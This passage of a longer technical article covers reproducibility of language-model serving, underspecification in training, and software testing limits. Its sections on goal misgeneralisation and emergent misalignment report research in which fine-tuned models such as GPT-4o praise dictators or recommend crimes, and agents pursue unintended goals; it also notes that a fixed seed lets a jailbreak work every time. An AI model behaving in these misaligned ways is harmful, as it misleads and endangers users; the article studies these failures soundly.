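After 16 training steps, at most 0.1% of the router's decisions had changed, and almost all of those were near-ties. By the end of training, 92% had changed, and the models' predictions differed about 80% as much as they would have with different random starting weights. For a similar model without experts, predictions differed only 12% as much. The risk is lower for a finished model, because in training each small change alters the weights and so affects every later step.

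Other people's requests can also affect the routing directly. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice of experts for one user's token can then depend on what other users have sent, and that this would happen even with perfect arithmetic. Engineers can still make a mixture-of-experts model repeatable, since Qwen3-235B is one and gave the 1,000 identical answers about Feynman.

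### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab timed a server producing 1,000 short texts with a smaller model. The normal version took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this result as a 61.5% slowdown. That figure is the increase in time, (42 − 26) / 26. The server's output per second falls by 38%, to 26/42 of its former level.

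LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own deterministic mode. This is also extra running time, averaged over six tests. Gond and colleagues measured the same program by throughput and found losses of 24% to 36%, while *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52%. Converting all the figures to both measures makes them easier to compare:

| Source | Extra running time | Throughput lost |
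|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 61.5% | 38% |
| LMSYS, average | 34.35% | 26% |
| Gond and colleagues | 32% to 56% | 24% to 36% |
| *IsoMoE*, highest figure | 108% | 52% |

The tests used different models, chips and workloads, so the table gives a range of costs and doesn't rank the methods.

Gond and colleagues object that this slowdown affects everyone in a batch even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In one of their tests, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to use the slow routines for the whole batch, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

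Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the normal fast routines and checks it afterwards. Suppose it has generated three tokens for a user who wants a repeatable answer. Before sending them, the program runs the model again over that stretch of text, always with the same number of tokens so that the order of addition doesn't change. If the check produces the same three tokens, the program sends them. If the second token differs, the program keeps the first, takes the second from the check, discards the third and continues from there.

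Checking is fast because the model can process existing text all at once, but has to generate new text one token at a time. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below normal mode. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 recalculated at most 11% of the tokens. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

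### Serving systems with a deterministic mode

Two widely used open-source serving programs now offer repeatable answers as an option. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, users turn on this option with a single setting, and it also works with random sampling if the seed is fixed. In LMSYS's tests of 50 trials each, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while deterministic mode produced the same output in all 50 trials.

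The other program is vLLM. Its *Batch Invariance* describes the deterministic mode as a beta feature for Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and lists dozens of models that have passed its tests, including several mixtures of experts. A separate edition covers Huawei's Ascend chips.

These modes help people who run their own servers, but customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers. OpenAI has let users set a seed and given them a code that helps them notice changes to its systems, but *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" answers. A provider can also replace a model without changing its name, and setting a seed will not then reproduce the old model's answers.

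### Lost updates and flaky tests in conventional code

Conventional programs that add floating-point numbers in parallel have the same rounding problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that researchers who run large scientific simulations have long struggled to reproduce their results exactly.

Conventional code can also vary without any rounding. Imagine a car park with two gates and a program that counts the cars inside. Each gate has its own thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the others. When a car enters, the thread reads the stored count, adds 1 and writes the result back. Suppose the count is 5 and two cars enter at almost the same moment:

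| Step | Thread for gate A | Thread for gate B | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | Reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Writes 6 | | 6 |
| 4 | | Writes 6 | 6 |

Two cars have entered, but the count has gone up by only one. If thread A had finished before thread B started, the count would have been 7. The code and the cars are the same in both cases, but the result depends on timing that the programmer did not control. Programmers call this a race condition, and one contributed to the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes the second thread wait until the first has written its result.

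Race conditions are one cause of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nobody has changed the code. Other causes include outside services that respond slowly and tests that leave data behind for the next one. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of projects that used Travis, a service that tests code automatically, in which 18% of test runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky. So about 2.3% of all runs were flaky failures.

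Other studies confirm that the problem is widespread. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 649 projects in OpenStack, a large family of cloud-computing programs, and found 1,535 flaky tests that affected more than one project. Such tests affected 55% of the projects. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that developers encountered flaky test failures about as often as genuine ones.

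*Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Hilton, 2025) cites a company whose developers spent 1.28% of their working time repairing flaky tests. Of the 810 flaky tests in the paper's own sample, 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, which suggests that the tests in each group share a cause.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 80 answers about Feynman, because a flaky result may come from the test or the network connection while the product works correctly. The studies still show that varying results are a routine problem in software with no learned component.

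### A small network on fixed hardware

A neural network can also be more repeatable than the car park program. Suppose the braking neuron runs on one processor core in a car. Its program handles one pair of readings at a time, so the batch size never changes, and it always performs the same few operations in the same order. A network with a million weights would be just as repeatable if its program also fixed the order of operations.

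Even a complicated setup can be repeatable if nothing in it changes. Xin checked that training a model twice with the work divided the same way gave bit-for-bit identical results. But a different chip or software version may add numbers in a different order, which is one reason a network's outputs can differ slightly between machines.

Whole-number arithmetic removes this problem too. As long as the total fits in the available space, a computer adds whole numbers exactly, so their order doesn't affect the result. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference*, Karim (2026) converted a small language model to whole numbers and got outputs that were identical to the last bit on an Apple processor and an AMD processor of a different design.

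Repeatability therefore depends on how a program organises its calculations, and both learned components and conventional code can have it or lack it.

### Whether repeatable answers are more correct

The Feynman experiment is not evidence that repeatability makes a model more accurate. Both birthplaces the model gave were correct, because Queens is part of New York City. If the model had learned the wrong birthplace, the batch-invariant routines would have produced the same mistake 1,000 times.

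Making a service repeatable can raise or lower its accuracy, because fixing the order of addition doesn't favor correct answers. Suppose a service always answers 90 out of 100 new questions correctly and always gets 6 wrong. The other 4 depend on near-ties, and it gets each of them right half the time, so it scores 92 on average. If engineers make the service repeatable, each of those 4 answers becomes always right or always wrong, and the score settles somewhere between 90 and 94.

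The variation can be larger than in this example. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites experiments in which accuracy on the same set of tasks moved by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature 0. A repeatable service would give the same score every time, which would make it easier to compare two models fairly. Repeatability would not show how a model handles questions outside the test, because it doesn't change the model's weights or, therefore, how it generalises.

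Karim also describes the whole-number version as exact "to the reference, not a better model", so it will usually repeat the mistakes of the floating-point original. In a test, it chose the same next token as the original at 509 of 512 positions in a text, and the other three were near-ties.

### The case against forcing one answer

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that forcing a single answer hides rare failures from testers and weakens methods that rely on variety. One such method is self-consistency, in which a program samples several solutions to a maths problem and takes the most common final answer, which is often more accurate than a single attempt. Repeatability can also help an attacker, since a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

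The paper proposes two less strict goals. One is that the probabilities of different answers stay the same from day to day, even if individual answers vary. The other is that the meaning stays the same when the wording changes. For many users, either would matter more than identical text.

Most of these objections apply to greedy decoding, not to repeatability. With SGLang's deterministic mode, a tester can draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 different seeds, count the failures, and later reproduce any of them from its seed. The answers still vary, but server load no longer affects them. The objection about attackers does hold for any service that always uses the same seed.

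### Replay, debugging and audit

The clearest benefit of repeatability is that engineers can replay a failure. If a service gives a customer a dangerous answer, engineers can rerun the saved request, get the same answer and look for the cause. Replaying a failure by an AI agent, which uses a language model to choose actions such as searching the web, requires a fuller record. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the documents the agent retrieved and the results its tools returned, because web pages and databases can change even when the seed is fixed.

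Repeatability also makes bugs in the serving software easier to find. If the answers always vary a little, a bug can pass for normal variation. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug in Anthropic's serving system went unnoticed for weeks. The model's weights were fine, but the bug sometimes prevented the system from choosing the most probable token, and users who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters.

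Developers also use repeatability in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. The programs that generate the answers and update the weights often round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the lab didn't correct for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when the lab made the two programs match exactly, but a standard statistical correction also worked. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, exact matching made training 2.4 times slower.

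Repeatability lets an outside auditor check which model a company is running. A provider might, for instance, save money by storing the weights with fewer digits without telling its customers. If runs are repeatable, the auditor can run the promised model on the same request and compare the answers. Karvonen and colleagues showed that approximate repeatability is often enough. With the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched between provider and auditor. After 300 tokens, their method could almost perfectly detect weights cut down to 4 bits each.

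Conventional software needed similar work before outsiders could check it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how projects such as Debian, a free operating system, have spent years making their builds reproducible. A build turns source code into a program a computer can run, and it is reproducible if anyone using the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. Users can then confirm that nobody has tampered with the program they downloaded, but not that the source code is free of bugs.

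## Training experiments: equal test scores, different behaviour

A server that always returns the same answer to the same input can still return answers that nobody planned. Training data specify the correct output only for the examples they contain. For any other input, the output depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure and chance. Researchers study this by training many networks in nearly the same way, checking that they score equally well on the standard test, and then comparing their outputs on other inputs.

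### A braking rule learned from too few examples

Suppose engineers collect training examples for the braking neuron only at speeds between 18 and 22 m/s. The correct rule is still to brake if the distance is less than 2 × speed. But the neuron also has an adjustable bias, so it could learn to brake if the distance is less than 1.5 × speed + 10.

| Speed | Correct rule brakes below | Learned rule brakes below |
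|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 36 m | 37 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m |
| 22 m/s | 44 m | 43 m |
| 40 m/s | 80 m | 70 m |
| 50 m/s | 100 m | 85 m |

Within the training range, the two rules' braking thresholds never differ by more than 1 m. If the test examples cover the same speeds, and obstacles are equally likely at any distance up to 100 m, the learned rule scores 99.5%. At 50 m/s, it is wrong in 15% of cases. For example, with an obstacle 90 m away, the correct rule brakes because its threshold is 100 m, but the learned rule does not because its threshold is 85 m.

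The starting weights can decide which rule the neuron learns. Take the gradient descent method from the earlier example, with the weight on distance held at −1, and average the slopes over examples spread evenly from 18 to 22 m/s. The weight on speed starts at 0. After about ten steps, the result depends on the starting value of the bias:

| Starting bias | Learned threshold | At 20 m/s | At 50 m/s |
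|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.995 × speed + 0.1 | 40 m | 100 m |
| 10 | 1.498 × speed + 10.1 | 40 m | 85 m |

More training would eventually bring the second neuron to the correct rule, but at this step size it takes about 100,000 steps to halve the remaining error. An engineer going by the test score would have stopped long before then.

The form of the network matters too. If the engineers had left out the bias, the threshold would be a weight times the speed. Training would set that weight to 2, and the neuron would be right at every speed. But the engineers would have needed to know in advance that the rule contains no constant.

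D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on fresh examples of the same kind as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the data are misleading. For instance, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped on the test set, so any network with the best possible score would have used them. With underspecification, a network that behaves well elsewhere can also get a top score, but nothing in the training selects it over the others.

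Models far simpler than neural networks can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model with only two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data can be used to estimate only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second.

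### One hundred BERTs and fifty image classifiers

The best-known experiment of this kind on language is by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. Each copy was trained further, on a smaller set of examples, to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer.

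On the usual test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies typically gave the same answer to 93% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentences that exposes shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will classify the second sentence as implied. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

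All the copies did badly on passive sentences, however. None got more than 4% right on questions such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". All the copies had learned the word-matching shortcut to some extent, and random differences determined how far they relied on it with other kinds of sentence.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 networks. The copies that could handle word order and those that could not were in separate basins, which are regions of low-loss weights separated by weights with higher loss. Once training enters one basin, small steps that reduce the loss are unlikely to take it to the other.

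D'Amour and colleagues did a similar experiment with pictures. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds, then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, altered versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (percentage points) |
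|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The falling averages reflect a lack of robustness. Underspecification shows up in the last column, where the networks differ about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images were only weakly related to scores on pixelated ones, so they could not have been used to pick the best network for pixelated images. On ObjectNet the overall scores were close, but any two networks gave different answers for about half of the images, compared with about a quarter for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

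A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate on every test but still underspecified. Its scores varied by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the networks' accuracy varied more than on the standard test set. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar types, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could therefore get a better or worse network by chance, and couldn't tell which from the standard test.

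### Newer experiments with language models

Since then, researchers have repeated the full training of some language models, which takes much more computation than fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Overall scores were mostly stable. Only two runs stood out, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training.

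Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Models of the same size with different seeds reached about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two such models would give the same answer about five times in eight. Two models with the same score can therefore differ considerably in which questions they get right.

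Larger models seem to differ less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if the training data contain less information about rare words.

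On some tasks, the runs fall into two groups. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and others had not, with few in between.

Zhao and colleagues also took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, replaced some of the last weights with random ones and trained each model again from 80 different starting points. One tenth of the new training data were multiple-choice questions. Some copies of the half-billion-weight model scored close to 0% on these questions because they had not relearned the required answer format, while others scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight model consistently scored around 25% or higher.

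*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed, tested on 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. For a test of that size, the usual margin of error from the choice of questions is 3.4 percentage points. The variation between runs was about twice as large, so a new training method could easily look better than an old one because of a lucky seed.

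Nobody has published an experiment like this on the largest commercial models, because a single training run can cost many millions of dollars. The trend with size suggests that these models would vary less on common inputs, but it is weak evidence about rare ones.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Underspecification can also affect what a system appears to be trying to achieve. In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. They rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

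Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The character still handled obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it usually passed the coin and continued to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the network had learned to go right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

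The network might have learned to go to the wall behind the coin rather than to go right, since both descriptions fit its behaviour. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

Unlike in the BERT experiment, the result was the same for several random seeds. Something about the network or the training method evidently made "go to the right" easier to learn than "reach the coin". So behaviour can be unspecified without varying from run to run, and an engineer who looks only for differences between seeds will miss such cases.

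Better training data can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to learn to find them anywhere.

A few unusual levels are not always enough to teach a network the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze game in which the cheese is nearly always in the corner. When only 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal. The network learned the intended goal when a second program kept selecting levels on which the network's reward was furthest below the best possible.

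People can easily misread what a network has learned. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training more than 1,000 networks in a simpler maze. A computer stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so a network can detect a yellow line from either colour channel. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some networks went for the gem and others for the line, although they differed only in their random seed. The networks' choices between a red and a green line explained a little over half of the variation in another test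 of colour against shape, so their apparent preference for colour was partly an arbitrary preference for one channel.

Of 512 networks trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well but strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who trained five or ten networks would probably not see one like it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether these unplanned choices follow a pattern. They trained 298 networks to find coloured shapes in mazes, many of them on one shape first and then on another, and tested them with pairs of objects. They used some of each network's results to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object the network would reach more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in the training had required the choices to be so consistent.

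In these networks, shape usually mattered more than colour. The order of training also mattered, because a network continued to favour features of the first goal after it had trained on the second. Brown and Young could partly predict a network's choices from its training history.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples that consisted only of a user's request for help with a program and a reply containing code with a security flaw. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers or users want.

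Nadaf (2026) summarises the original figures in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of flawed code, but in this training data the users asked for the code for a security course. This model showed far less misalignment, so flawed code alone could not explain the effect.

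Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. In each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each type of answer with three seeds. Wrong answers in any field led to broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

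The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for bad answers instead of showing it examples. However, most of their training data came from a language model. When they used wrong answers written by people, they got broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

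Later experiments confirm the basic effect in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates on 168 unrelated prompts of 26.8% for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment.

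Domingues and colleagues found that two models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways, such as deceiving users more often or giving more dangerous advice. But they trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

Other details of the original finding are less secure. Betley and colleagues found that flawed code led to misaligned answers more often than the same code in an educational setting. Nadaf repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and found the opposite order, with misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time for the flawed code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the same code in an educational setting.

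There is also some doubt about how easily developers can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o's normal behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found at first that only 40 seemed enough to restore a Qwen model and even protect it against further bad training. They then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training could misalign the model again.

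### Why the narrow lesson spreads

At least two kinds of model would fit the flawed code equally well, because the training data contain only programming tasks. One writes insecure programs and is otherwise normal, while the other acts like a malicious person in general. The data therefore don't determine which kind training produces, and researchers still have to explain why it so often produces the second.

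Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal values into many individual patterns. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", had become much more active. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in a misaligned model, the bad behaviour decreased.

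Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents for texts connected with those patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model learns to imitate such characters during its initial training on web text, and that narrow fine-tuning then makes the imitation more likely.

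Nadaf's results support this explanation. He identified a group of "persona" directions in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may partly explain the reduction.

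A rival explanation is that fine-tuning on the narrow task changes weights that also affect many other tasks, and that there is no persona. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because each research group has tested its explanation on different models and data.

Chance seems to play a smaller part here than it did with BERT. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the pace of fine-tuning to look for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal numerical values before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Earlier training apparently had a large effect on the result, though the fine-tuning data contain no record of it.

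### What fixing every seed would change

Most of these experiments involve chance during training, but the finished networks are fixed. A BERT copy that gets every swapped sentence wrong will get the same sentences wrong if it is tested again. A misaligned chatbot's sampled answers vary, but their probabilities stay the same after fine-tuning.

In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), Leventi-Peetz and Östreich of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency found that trained image classifiers gave practically the same results on several machines, but that making the training repeatable took more than fixing the random seeds. They treat underspecification as a separate question.

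Even if engineers manage to fix every random choice in training, they make the resulting behaviour reproducible without choosing it. If McCoy and colleagues had used the same initial final-layer weights and example order every time, they would have got 100 identical copies of BERT. Those copies might all have scored 0% on the swapped sentences, or all 66%, and the usual test would not have shown which. Similarly, a braking neuron whose bias always starts at 10 will always learn to brake below 85 m at 50 m/s.

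Using a fixed seed can even hide the problem, because an engineer who always trains with the same seed sees only one of the possible networks. With several seeds, the engineer may notice that the networks disagree and look for the reason.

More information narrows the possibilities. A few examples at 50 m/s would determine the braking rule, just as a few misplaced coins helped in CoinRun. For the epidemic model, D'Amour and colleagues point to medical data on how long patients stay infectious. But someone has to think of the missing case before collecting data on it, and for a network that accepts any image or any text, there are too many cases to list.

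### Programs written to the same specification

Conventional programs can also pass the same tests and behave differently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on this in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. That works well if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

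Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than if their failures had been independent.

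Some of the programmers had independently made the same mistake. The specification required them to compare certain angles using a limited number of digits, but some compared the cosines instead, which gives a different result for very small angles. An angle of 0.002 radians is twice as large as one of 0.001, but to five decimal places both have a cosine of 1.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT also shared many errors, with all 100 getting the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test questions wrong. Each copy got 16% of the questions wrong, and if those errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no question that every copy missed. Some of the 526 had doubtful "correct" answers, and others needed knowledge of the world that the model lacked. Training a network several times therefore doesn't guarantee independent failures, any more than hiring several programmers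 does.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the specification determined the right answer for every input, so a program that gave another answer contained a bug. Conventional code can also be underspecified in the stricter sense that nobody has said what should happen. The C programming language provides a well-known example:

```
x + 1 > x
```

This is true for ordinary whole numbers. But if *x* is the largest value that a signed integer can hold, the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. One compiler may produce a program in which the sum wraps round to a negative number, making the comparison false. Another may assume that the sum never overflows and replace the comparison with "true". Both programs will pass any test in which *x* is below that largest value.

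Even the if-statement in the braking example behaves in a way nobody chose. If a reversing car reports its speed as −3 m/s, the program compares the distance with −6 and never brakes. The programmer probably did not think about reversing, but the code still produces an output, much as a network does for an input unlike any of its training examples.

Such choices are easier to find and discuss in conventional code than in a large neural network. A reviewer can read the if-statement and ask what happens when the speed is negative, without running the program. If a programmer had written 1.5 × speed + 10, a colleague could ask where the 10 came from and argue that the formula is wrong at high speeds. Someone could do the same with a single neuron, whose three numbers are easy to read, but not with the roughly 110 million weights of the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues used.

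The C standard lists its undefined cases in an annex, and tools warn programmers about many of them. Nobody can draw up such a list for BERT. McCoy and colleagues learned how their networks treated swapped subjects and objects only by testing them on sentences written for that purpose.

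## Testing and formal proof: how much of the input space can be checked

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. In the usual format, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The number of different pictures is therefore

256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,508

A computer that had tested a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Most possible pictures are coloured noise that no camera will produce, but nobody can list the rest.

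Conventional code often has an input space just as large. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, might receive a text file of 150,528 bytes. A byte also has 256 possible values, so there are as many such files as there are pictures. Even the braking if-statement accepts about 3 × 10³⁸ different inputs if the car stores speed and distance as 64-bit numbers. Nobody tests either program on every input. Networks differ from conventional code in how much a tester can learn from a few inputs, rather than in the size of the input space alone.

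### Choosing tests from the branches in the code

The if-statement divides all its inputs into two classes, those for which the car brakes and those for which it doesn't. A tester can pick a few cases from each class and a few close to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. At 20 m/s the boundary is 40 m, so 39 m and 41 m are good choices. If the programmer had typed 1.8 instead of 2, the car would not brake at 39 m and the test would fail.

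Larger programs divide their inputs in the same way. A parser, the part of a compiler that works out the structure of the source code, has separate branches for numbers, names, opening brackets and so on. The same few lines handle every opening bracket in every file, so a tester who has tried brackets in a handful of places has good reason to expect the right result elsewhere. Tests with an empty file, a missing bracket and a very long name each represent a huge number of other files.

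The method can miss faults, because the code may treat two inputs differently even though the tester put them in the same class. The missile-defence programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 tests, and some still failed on very small angles. But a reviewer could have found the faulty comparison by reading the code.

A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions. Within each region, the same ReLUs are on, meaning that their inputs are positive, and the whole network is a linear formula. However, 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Many never occur, but nobody assigned a meaning to those that do. No region corresponds to "pedestrian at night" the way a parser's branch corresponds to "opening bracket", so a tester can't pick one such picture to represent the rest.

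For small networks, a computer can check each region instead. TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that splits the input space into small parts and calculates exactly what the network can output in each. Daniel Kapla, one of its developers, says that applying it to a system like ChatGPT would take an unimaginable amount of computing power.

If a network has only a few inputs, engineers can also test it on a fine grid of input values. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by an aviation researcher at Collins Aerospace, lists this among the options for simple systems. For the braking neuron, covering speeds up to 40 m/s and distances up to 200 m, both in steps of 0.1, takes 401 × 2,001 = 802,401 tests, which run in a few seconds. If the program also rounds every sensor reading to the nearest grid point before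 the neuron receives it, the tests cover every case that can occur and amount to a proof.

### Why one test can cover all the code

Structural coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires tests that run every statement, take every branch both ways and show that each condition in a branch can change the result. The tests are based on the requirements, so if they never run some line, either a test is missing or the line does something that isn't in the requirements. If a programmer had left a line in the braking program that switched it off above 38 m/s, tests at ordinary speeds would never run that line, and the coverage report would flag it.

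The code that runs a neural network looks roughly like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        total = bias
        for each input to the neuron:
            total = total + weight * input
        output = max(0, total)
```

Any input executes every line, and a single test can even take both branches of the ReLU in the last line. In the small network that also brakes within 5 m, an obstacle 4 m away at 1 m/s leaves one ReLU off and turns the other on. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can give 100% coverage of a network.

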